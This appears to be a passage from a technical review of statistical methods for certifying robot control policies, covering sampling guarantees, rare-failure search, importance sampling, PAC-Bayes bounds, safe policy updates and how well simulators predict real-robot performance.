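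However, the guarantee does not limit how badly the policy performs in the remaining 5%. In the scalar example, if $\delta$ is normal with standard deviation 0.05, the cost is infinite in 1.4% of environments. A sample of 59 draws has a 44% chance of including none of these environments, in which case the worst recorded cost is finite. The guarantee still holds, since 1.4% is less than 5%. With 299 draws, the chance of missing them all falls to 1.6%.

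The guarantee also depends on the sampling distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the cost exceeds 36 in 5% of environments, but if the true standard deviation is 0.10, it exceeds 36 in 21%. A particular robot has a single true value of $\delta$, so in that case the distribution has to represent the designer's uncertainty about that value.

The tester must choose the policy before making the draws, since a policy tuned on the 59 environments could do unusually well in them. Scenario optimization, which *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses to verify controllers, extends the result to choices made with the same draws. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, the chance that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new draws violates the solution is at most

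$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $d = 1$, this is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ again, and the one variable is the smallest recorded return. With ten variables, the required number of draws rises from 59 to 311. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the bound does not cover it, and the simplest remedy is to test the trained network on fresh draws.

### Noisy episodes

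If returns vary between episodes in the same environment, running one episode in each of 59 environments supports a claim about single episodes, namely that at most 5% of new episodes, each in a newly drawn environment, would have a return below the lowest of the 59. A claim about *average* returns requires several episodes per environment and a margin for noise.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the tester averages 100 episodes in each environment. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured average for the environment with the lowest true average is more than 12.2 too high with probability at most 5%. The lowest measured average in the test can't be higher than that environment's measured average, so subtracting 12.2 from the lowest measured average gives a bound no higher than the lowest true average. At most 5% of new environments have a true average below this bound. The confidence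 is now 90%, because the draw of environments and the noise in the measured averages can each make the bound wrong with probability 5%.

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of possible returns. For one navigation policy, GS and colleagues measured a mean return of 26 over 10,000 episodes, but their lower limit on the true mean was −274. The margin of 300 implies they allowed for a range of about 20,000.

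### Trials without a failure

Often the main question is whether the robot fails at all. If it fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since $\ln 20$ is almost 3. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the limit at about 1%.

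The trials must be independent, so a claim about many environments requires a new environment for each trial. Running 30 episodes in each of ten environments is not enough. If the policy always fails in 1% of environments, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 90% of the time, however many episodes the tester runs in each.

When some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit replaces $3/n$. It is the failure rate at which the trials would produce that few failures or fewer only 5% of the time. GS and colleagues reject a policy if this limit exceeds 5%. They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. On a simulated car, one policy failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, and they rejected it because the upper limit was 5.1%. Another policy reached the goal every time but exceeded the budget in 20% of episodes. Their tests also change mass,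 friction and control delay, and the policy that came closest to passing on the car was unreliable with delays.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds the zero-failure rule into training. Each scenario combines a starting state with a series of disturbances. A policy passes if it stays within the safety limits and earns at least a stated return in every sampled scenario. A pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or a low return, and a fixed sample of 459 scenarios is large enough for this claim. If the policy fails a scenario, that scenario is added to the training set, and verification starts over after further training.

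Whenever a policy passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and tries again. For a quadrotor, the final region had 224 times the volume of the one certified for a linear controller using a Lyapunov function. Four policies trained by standard deep reinforcement learning with domain randomization broke safety limits in 3% to 54% of scenarios across the two test systems. The verified policies also worked on a real quadrotor and a real pole on a cart, including in wind from a large fan.

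Even if the tester restarts the verification for each new policy, repeated attempts raise the chance that a policy passes when it should not. A policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has at most a 1% chance of passing one verification. If training produces 20 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18%. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass within 1%, the tester has to divide that 1% among the attempts.

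### Searching for rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, by the $3/n$ rule. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem early for learned policies in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall therefore takes about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training took.

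They sped up the search with a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from given starting conditions. The final policy fails too rarely to provide training data, so the predictor learns from episodes recorded during training, when the policy was weaker. Its inputs include the stage of training and the amount of exploration noise. To search for a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails.

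For the humanoid, the search typically needed 33 episodes. The average time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall was a failure. The search there took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

The predictor works only if the final policy fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) retested it on a learned braking controller for a car, varying the car's starting speed and the size, position and friction of a patch of road. Random testing took 30,298 episodes per failure on average, and the predictor took 24. But the predictor's quality varied greatly between training runs, because policies do not improve steadily and early failures may be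 a poor guide to how the final controller fails. A probability distribution fitted to the recorded failures needed 6 episodes per failure, and it can incorporate new failures as testing finds them.

### Estimating how often failures occur

When a search chooses the test conditions, the tester has to correct for that choice to estimate how often the policy fails in ordinary episodes. One failure in 33 chosen episodes, for example, does not imply a 3% failure rate in ordinary ones. Importance sampling makes the correction by drawing conditions $x$ from a distribution $q$ that favours failures and weighting each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution. The average weight, counting successes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as $q$ can produce every condition that leads to failure.

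In the scalar example, let $\delta$ have a standard deviation of 0.025, and count an infinite cost as a failure. The cost is infinite when $\delta$ exceeds 0.1101, which happens about once in 188,000 draws. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 19 million ordinary draws. If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.11 and the same standard deviation, about half the draws fail, and 500 weighted draws give the same precision.

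If failure is partly random, the best $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$. Uesato and colleagues used their predictor in place of $f$. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, then took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. In the driving task, it took 750 instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the failure rate requires covering every kind of failure.

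A poor choice of $q$ can make the estimate unreliable. In the scalar example, if the shifted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.017 instead of 0.025, the variance of the estimate is infinite. Large values of $\delta$ are then so rare under $q$ that the few that occur receive very large weights. Until one occurs, the estimate looks stable and is usually too low. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict $q$ so that the variance is always finite, but they warn that even a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of samples.

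A common safeguard is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, and standard confidence limits for bounded quantities apply. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) fits a model of the risk to locate regions where failures are likely, then uses such a mixture to compute a high-confidence limit on the failure probability. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture, for a four-legged Go2 robot whose learned policy fails in about 0.036% of episodes, so ordinary sampling would take about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures.

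### Training and testing in the same environments

All of these methods test a finished policy on new samples. PAC-Bayes bounds (short for "probably approximately correct" Bayes) instead allow the same environments to serve for both training and certification. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted them from the theory of supervised learning. The designer chooses a distribution $Q_0$ over policies before seeing any environments, and training on $N$ environments turns it into another distribution $Q$. The robot then runs a policy drawn at random from $Q$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the expected cost in a new environment from the same distribution satisfies

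$$C(Q) \le \hat{C}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

$\hat{C}(Q)$ is the average cost in the training environments, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far training moved the distribution from $Q_0$. The penalty in the bound grows with this divergence because a larger move gives training more freedom to fit the particular environments used. If $Q_0$ gives 50 policies equal probability and training puts all the probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. At 99% confidence, the penalty is then 0.24 with 100 environments and 0.026 with 10,000.

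Majumdar and colleagues tested such a set of 50 policies on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The theorem would also apply to random masses or friction coefficients. Disturbances during a run do not increase the penalty if they are independent of the choice of policy. The table compares a slightly tighter form of the bound with the collision rate in 100,000 new environments.

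| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound for 100 environments is about twice the measured collision rate, but a separate test on 100 fresh environments would not have given a tighter one, since nine collisions would give a 99% Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 18%. More flexible policies can loosen the bound. When Majumdar and colleagues trained a policy with ten adjustable parameters on 100 environments, the measured collision rate fell to 7.5% but the bound rose to 22.4%.

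They also extend the bound to new environments from a different distribution, if its KL divergence from the training distribution is at most $B$. The calculation first bounds the collision rate $c$ under the training distribution. It then finds the largest rate $c'$ for which the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $c'$ and one with probability $c$ is at most $B$. In the test, the new obstacles were larger on average and $B$ was 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the method guaranteed a success rate of 80.3%, and the measured rate was 91.8%. Most of this gap would remain with more data, because the guarantee covers every shift with divergence up to $B$, including more harmful ones. Even if the designer knew the collision rate under the training distribution was 5.4%, the guaranteed success rate would be only about 83%.

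This extension is better suited to changes in a population of environments than to transfer to a single robot. If the simulator draws the robot's mass from a continuous range and the real robot has one fixed mass, the KL divergence is infinite, even if that mass is in the middle of the range. The divergence is also infinite if the real environments include a motor delay that the simulator never produces.

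A real drone running a policy from this method avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials (90%), which is consistent with the 88.6% guarantee from simulation. But 20 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, because at 95% confidence they only show that the true success rate is above about 72%.

### Certifying a new policy with an old policy's data

The guarantees so far hold for the distribution that produced the test environments. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, instead certifies a candidate policy for the real system, using recordings of a safe baseline policy running on that system. Here, a policy is "safe" if its expected discounted safety cost is at most some limit $\ell$, so a safe policy may still have bad runs.

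Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost from the baseline's recordings by importance sampling. The probability of a recorded run is a product of two kinds of factors: the probabilities that the policy chose each action, and the probabilities that the environment produced each next state. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The weight after $t$ steps depends only on the two policies:

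$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's cost on the real system. The simulator does not enter the calculation, and the candidate does not have to run on the real system first.

The baseline must choose its actions partly at random, because its recordings contain no information about actions it never takes. The two policies must also be similar. If the candidate gives a recorded action a probability of 0.6 and the baseline gives it 0.5, the weight grows by a factor of 1.2. Ten such steps multiply the weight by about 6, and a hundred multiply it by about 80 million. Dejavu therefore penalizes candidates in training for moving far from the baseline and caps the cumulative weight at $e \approx 2.72$.

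To decide whether the candidate is safe, Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of the $n$th recorded run and $m$ the cost limit, both divided by the largest possible weighted cost. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the costs will be below the limit:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left(1 + \lambda_n(m - Y_n)\right).$$

The gambler must choose the stake $\lambda_n$ before seeing $Y_n$. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The candidate passes when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. The tester can check after every batch of recordings without increasing the risk of error, unlike with an ordinary confidence interval.

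One of the benchmarks, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, shows how much data this takes. The cost limit is 5, but the weighted cost of a run can reach 272. Each run can therefore multiply the capital by at most 1.0094. The first test permits an error of 1.9%, so the capital must reach 53. Even a candidate with no safety cost would need about 430 runs of 1,000 steps. A candidate that uses half the cost limit would need at least 850 runs on average, and each test can add at most 1,024 runs.

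### An error budget for unlimited updates

If every test had the same chance of error, enough updates would eventually make an unsafe deployment likely. Dejavu divides a total budget $\alpha$ into shares of

$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

These are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of $\alpha$, which add up to $\alpha$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 7.5%, and another 2.5% covers the risk that the initial policy is unsafe. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy is therefore at most 10%, however many updates follow.

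With one share per test, the hundredth test could permit an error of only 0.0007%. To avoid such strict tests, Dejavu passes the error allowance of a successful test on to the next one. This is valid because the guarantee concerns the first unsafe deployment. If the new policy is safe, the test made no error and its allowance can be reused. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't change that. When a candidate fails, the test's allowance is used up, but the recordings can be reused for the next candidate because the baseline has not changed.

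### Assumptions and results

The guarantee requires bounded costs, a safe initial policy, and candidate policies that have not learned from the current baseline's recordings or test results. It also assumes that runs are independent and that the real dynamics stay the same, so it does not cover a robot whose joints wear out.

A more immediate problem is that the proof assumes no weight ever reaches the cap. Without a cap, the average weight is 1 at every step, so an average below 1 shows that the cap has lowered some weights. Tangri and Calliess report averages of 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for a navigation task and 0.98 for crossing a frozen lake, so the formal guarantee does not fully apply to these experiments. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, which makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass. With an average weight of 0.80 at every step, the estimate could be too low by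 as much as 20, four times the running robot's cost limit.

The theory also adds an allowance for costs that occur after a recording ends. For the frozen lake, where recordings last 100 steps, this allowance is 36.6. The cost limit is 1.4, so no candidate could pass if the allowance were included. The experiments presumably omit it because the episodes end within 100 steps.

An optimistic simulator increases the amount of data needed because it produces candidates whose real cost is near or above the limit. Those near the limit need more recordings to pass, and those above it should fail. Tangri and Calliess bound this effect with the simulation lemma. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their bound allows the cost to increase by nearly twice the running robot's limit when the total variation error is only 0.1% per step.

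The experiments deliberately used optimistic simulators. For example, moves on the frozen lake succeeded half the time in the simulator but only 30% to 40% of the time in the "production" environment that stood in for reality. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu met its safety target on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of these, the earlier method HCPI, also tests candidates on a baseline's data, but it barely improved on its initial policy. SPiDR also stayed safe, though it again needed trials in each production environment to tune its penalty. CPO, which trained directly in production, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

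Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the chance of an unsafe deployment is at most 10%. Even if none of them produced an unsafe deployment, the 95% upper confidence limit would be 14%. The production environments were also simulations. The running task used an average of 9.57 million production steps per training run, which would take a physical robot about 53 hours to record at 50 steps a second.

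## Whether simulated tests predict performance on real robots

A guarantee from simulated trials applies to a real robot only as far as the simulator behaves like that robot. Engineers can measure the gap between predicted and actual next states, then design a controller that tolerates it. They can also run the same policies in matched simulated and real trials and compare the success rates.

### Simulation-gap functions

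The error tubes described earlier needed a limit on the size of the disturbance. A simulation-gap function is such a limit, and it can vary with the state and the action. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, compute one for a simple mathematical model $f$ and a detailed simulator $\hat f$. For each state variable $i$, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ that satisfies

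$$|\hat f_i(s,u) - f_i(s,u)| \le \gamma_i(s,u)$$

for every state $s$ and action $u$ in a bounded region.

Sangeerth and Jagtap cover the region with a grid and run one step of both systems from every grid point. They then train a small neural network to output values above all the measured differences while keeping its highest output low. As in a perturbation sweep, Lipschitz constants limit how much the true difference and the network's output can change between grid points. Adding these two amounts to the network's output gives an upper bound on the difference across the whole region. The bound is guaranteed to hold if the simulator is deterministic and the Lipschitz constants are right, but they estimate the constant of the true difference from data, and the estimate can be too low.

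One test used a wheeled robot that can drive in any direction. The mathematical model moves the robot by its commanded speed times 0.3 seconds, and the detailed version runs in the simulator Gazebo. The network's estimate of the gap between the two peaked at 0.11 metres in one direction and 0.08 metres in the other. The allowance for the space between grid points added about 0.20 metres, so the total can reach 0.31 metres, about as far as the robot drives in one step at full speed. In Gazebo, a controller designed for the mathematical model alone hit an obstacle, while one that also allowed for the gap reached its target. On a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, only the controller that allowed for the gap kept the angle between 0 and 0.2 radians.

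Many simulators add random noise to sensors and motors, so the next state varies from run to run. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state, which it estimates by repeating each step 1,000 times. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance is at most $M$, the average of $n$ runs is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(n\delta^2)$.

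In the Gazebo simulator, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier method, which ignored the noise, produced a controller that collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position. By the $3/n$ rule, its collision rate from that position in Gazebo is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

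The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result, partly because it concerns averages. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path goes safely down the middle. The guarantee's probability also applies to each state and action separately, not to all of them at once. Sangeerth and colleagues state a confidence of 95.95% for the TurtleBot, but their own formula gives only about 57% for the variance limits and margins they list.

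The gap functions are also too large for the controller to overcome. The TurtleBot moves at most 0.01 metres per step, while the stated gap is about 0.112 metres. (The paper's formula gives about 0.022, which is still twice the largest move.) A disturbance of that size could push the robot into any obstacle, whatever the controller did. The pendulum's angle likewise changes by at most 0.0025 radians per step, while its gap function allows an error of nearly 0.012. If the error always had the same sign, the angle would leave its permitted range within 22 steps. The guarantee therefore can't follow from these gap functions, and the 1,000 runs are better evidence.

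Both papers measure the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and leave real-world data to future work. Covering the TurtleBot's positions and headings at the stated spacing takes at least 4.9 million starting states. With 441 actions per state and 1,000 repetitions of each, that is about two trillion simulator steps. This is too many for the reported 8.7 hours of data collection, so the actual samples were probably much sparser. The measurements would be far harder on a real TurtleBot, where a single starting state would take 441,000 trials, or 51 days at ten seconds each.

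### Correlation, ranking and success rates

Comparing whole trials is more practical, because nobody has to place the robot in millions of exact states. Suppose $N$ policies have real success rates $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and simulated success rates $S_1, \dots, S_N$. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs are to a rising straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}},$$

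where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Both run from −1 to 1.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misranks policies, giving more weight to mistakes between policies whose real success rates differ more. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. MMRV is the average of these values, so 0 is best.

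In this example, simulator X halves every success rate, and simulator Y is much closer to reality but swaps the two worst policies.

| | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Policy B | 70% | 35% | 70% |
| Policy C | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| Policy D | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.93 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.10 |
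| Average error | | 30 points | 6 points |

Simulator X correctly identifies the best policy. But if the job requires a 60% success rate, an engineer who trusts X will reject all four policies, including two that are good enough. None of the three ranking and correlation measures detects this error.

### Evidence from robot arms

Most recent comparisons involve vision-language-action models, which are policies that read camera images and a written instruction. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a short video of a real scene into a simulated copy, usually with less than 20 minutes of human work. They copied six real environments with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting tape into a container, then ran each policy 20 times in every real environment and 50 times in its copy. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9, and the lowest for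 any environment was 0.81. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

These correlations are computed from only a few policies. With four policies, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would correlate above 0.81 about one time in ten. Six environments provide stronger evidence than one, but the tests are not independent because the same policies appear in all of them.

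The high correlations also required 1,000 steps of extra training on a mixture of real demonstrations and simulated ones from outside the test environments. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. However, the training changes the policy's weights, so the simulated success rate is for the retrained policy rather than the original.

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, tested policies without extra training in a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes. Simulated results for picking up objects correlated strongly with real results (Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98). The real results came from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a benchmark that collects real-robot trials from many laboratories, so the simulated scenes were not copies of the real ones. The correlations show that the simulator ranks policies well on average, but not whether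 it is accurate for a particular kitchen. Correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors were also positive, but they came from fewer real trials and had wider error bars.

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated copy of a workspace to generate training data, and checked it by running three policies on two tasks in both simulation and reality. The policies ranked the same in both, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0 and Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. In five of the six comparisons, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. In the sixth, which involved a policy that mostly failed, the two rates were equal.

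With 15 trials per policy and task, each trial accounts for 6.7 points, so each of these differences amounts to one or two trials. All five are in the same direction, which would happen about 6% of the time if the simulator were equally likely to be too high or too low. The perfect rankings are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six.

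### Agreement depends on what changes

These results leave open whether a simulator predicts the *effect* of a change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests this for several kinds of change: lighting and image quality, object layout, the wording of the instruction, and unfamiliar objects. The study ran five policies on nine tasks in three simulators and on a real robot arm, with 1,115 real trials in total. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings. (SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects.)

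| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the images changed. Some of the disagreement is noise. Each real success rate comes from about 45 trials, so its standard error can be 7 percentage points, which is enough to swap the order of policies with similar success rates.

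The study also compares how much different changes reduce performance. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced it most, followed by changes of layout. In VLA-Arena, layout changes had the largest effect and unfamiliar objects a much smaller one, so an engineer relying on VLA-Arena would probably work on the wrong problem. REALM ranked these two in the same order as the real robot, and visual changes had the smallest effect in both.

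Light fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' relative sensitivity to different changes matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the policies overfitting to the simulated tasks and becoming less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

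### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If an engineer needs the real success rate of one policy, real trials can correct the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw $n + N$ environments at random and run the policy in a simulated copy of each. They then pick $n$ of the environments at random for real trials. With $Y_i$ for a real score and $Z_i$ for the matching simulated score, the estimate of the average real score is

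$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} Z_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - Z_i\right),$$

where the first $n$ environments are the ones with real trials. Suppose the simulated average is 0.57 over 760 environments. In 60 of them the robot also ran for real, averaging 0.70 against 0.60 in simulation. The correction is 0.10 and the estimate 0.67.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its average error appears with opposite signs in the two sums and cancels. The method, called SureSim, computes a confidence interval with a betting procedure related to the one in Dejavu. The interval is valid for any number of trials if the scores have known limits and the environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

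The simulator's accuracy determines how much it helps. With many simulated trials, the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the difference between real and simulated scores, $Y_i - Z_i$, varies. Simulation therefore helps only if this difference varies less than the real score $Y_i$ does. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

This correlation is across environments for one policy, whereas the PolaRiS correlations are across policies. A simulator can be good at identifying the best policy but unable to predict which objects that policy will drop.

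Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 real trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Without the simulator, an interval that narrow would take about 80 real trials, so the method saved roughly a quarter of them.

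For a second policy, objects started in one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the method saved more than 20% of real trials. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved none. The simulated results evidently predicted the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not which objects would be difficult in the easy positions.

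The experiments don't fully meet the assumption about random draws. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so most of the extra simulated trials used different objects from a public repository. If those objects are on average 5 points easier in simulation, the estimate with 700 extra trials is about 4.6 points too high, and the confidence interval does not account for this error.

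### Mass, friction and delay

None of these robot-arm studies varies mass, friction or delay in a controlled way. Jain and colleagues vary the scenes and image quality. Kim and colleagues vary the wording of instructions, the lighting, the arm's starting pose and what the cameras can see. Covering the wrist camera, for instance, cut one policy's success rate to 2%, but they measured these effects only in simulation. Sato and colleagues vary the positions of objects. Unfamiliar objects differ in weight and friction, but also in shape and appearance, so a failure can't be traced to weight or friction.

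Jain and colleagues gave a policy real camera images while the real arm copied the joint positions of a simulated arm, and the policy's performance did not drop. With simulated images and real arm motion, it dropped by about 25%. The first result is evidence that the simulated arm motion is accurate, but it gives no evidence about simulated friction or object weight, because the real gripper was still touching real objects. PolaRiS uses default values and user estimates for these.

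Some tests on legged and flying robots do change the dynamics. ContractionPPO's four-legged robot kept its handstand in strong wind, and Curcio and colleagues flew their quadrotor in front of a large fan. These tests show that the policies coped with wind on real robots, but not that a simulator can predict the wind's effect. That would require comparing simulated and real performance at several wind speeds.

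Close agreement between simulated and real tests under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that they will agree under changed ones, because an error in the simulator may have no effect until conditions change. The simulated gripper from the earlier friction example can hold 1.02 kg. If the real friction coefficient is 0.4 instead of the simulated 0.5, the real gripper can hold only 0.82 kg. With a 0.5 kg object, both grippers succeed every time, so the results match. With a 0.9 kg object, the simulated gripper always succeeds and the real one always fails.

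A simulator can also be wrong because it leaves out a mechanism. In the scalar system with the policy $u = -0.2s$, suppose the real motor can't push harder than 0.2 and the simulator omits this limit. From $s = 1$, the simulated and real costs are both 9.17. If a steady wind adds 0.05 to every step, both are 54.6. With a wind of 0.12, the simulated state settles at 1.2 and the cost is 118, but the real motor reaches its limit, so the state grows without bound and the cost is infinite. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar effect in batteries, whose voltage drops when the motors draw a heavy load, so a robot may lack torque during fast movements even though it has enough for slow ones.

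### A paired test of changed physics

A test of the simulator's predictions would apply the same physical change to the real robot and the simulated one. Delay is the easiest change to match, because software can hold back every command by, say, 20 or 40 milliseconds in both. For mass, the tester can bolt known weights to the robot and add the same mass and rotational inertia to the simulated body. For friction, the tester can swap floor coverings and measure the friction of each with a force gauge. The tester should keep the policies frozen and record the simulated results before the real trials begin. Testing the settings on the real robot in random order helps keep the effects of a draining battery or a warming motor from being mistaken for effects of the added weight.

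The quantity of interest is the difference between the real and simulated effects of the change:

$$D = \left(Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{nominal}}\right) - \left(Z_{\text{changed}} - Z_{\text{nominal}}\right),$$

where $Y$ and $Z$ are now the real and simulated success rates. If real success falls from 90% to 50% when the robot carries 3 kg, and simulated success falls from 80% to 75%, then $D$ is −35 points. The simulator was off by only 10 points at the nominal weight, and it missed almost all of the effect of the load. A simulator that is always 10 points too low has a $D$ of zero, and it can still show how much a load hurts.

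Measuring $D$ takes many real trials. With success rates near 50% and plenty of simulated trials, 20 real trials at each of two settings give a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 190 real trials at each setting. SureSim could reduce the number of real trials needed, but only if simulated and real scores are still correlated at the changed setting.

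Comparing points of failure can require much less testing when failure is abrupt. In the gripper example, the tester can start with a 0.5 kg object and add 50 grams at a time. The real gripper drops the object at 0.85 kg, on the eighth lift, while the simulated one doesn't drop it until 1.05 kg. A few repetitions would show how much the threshold varies. A walking robot can be tested the same way, with weights on its back and a safety harness to catch it.
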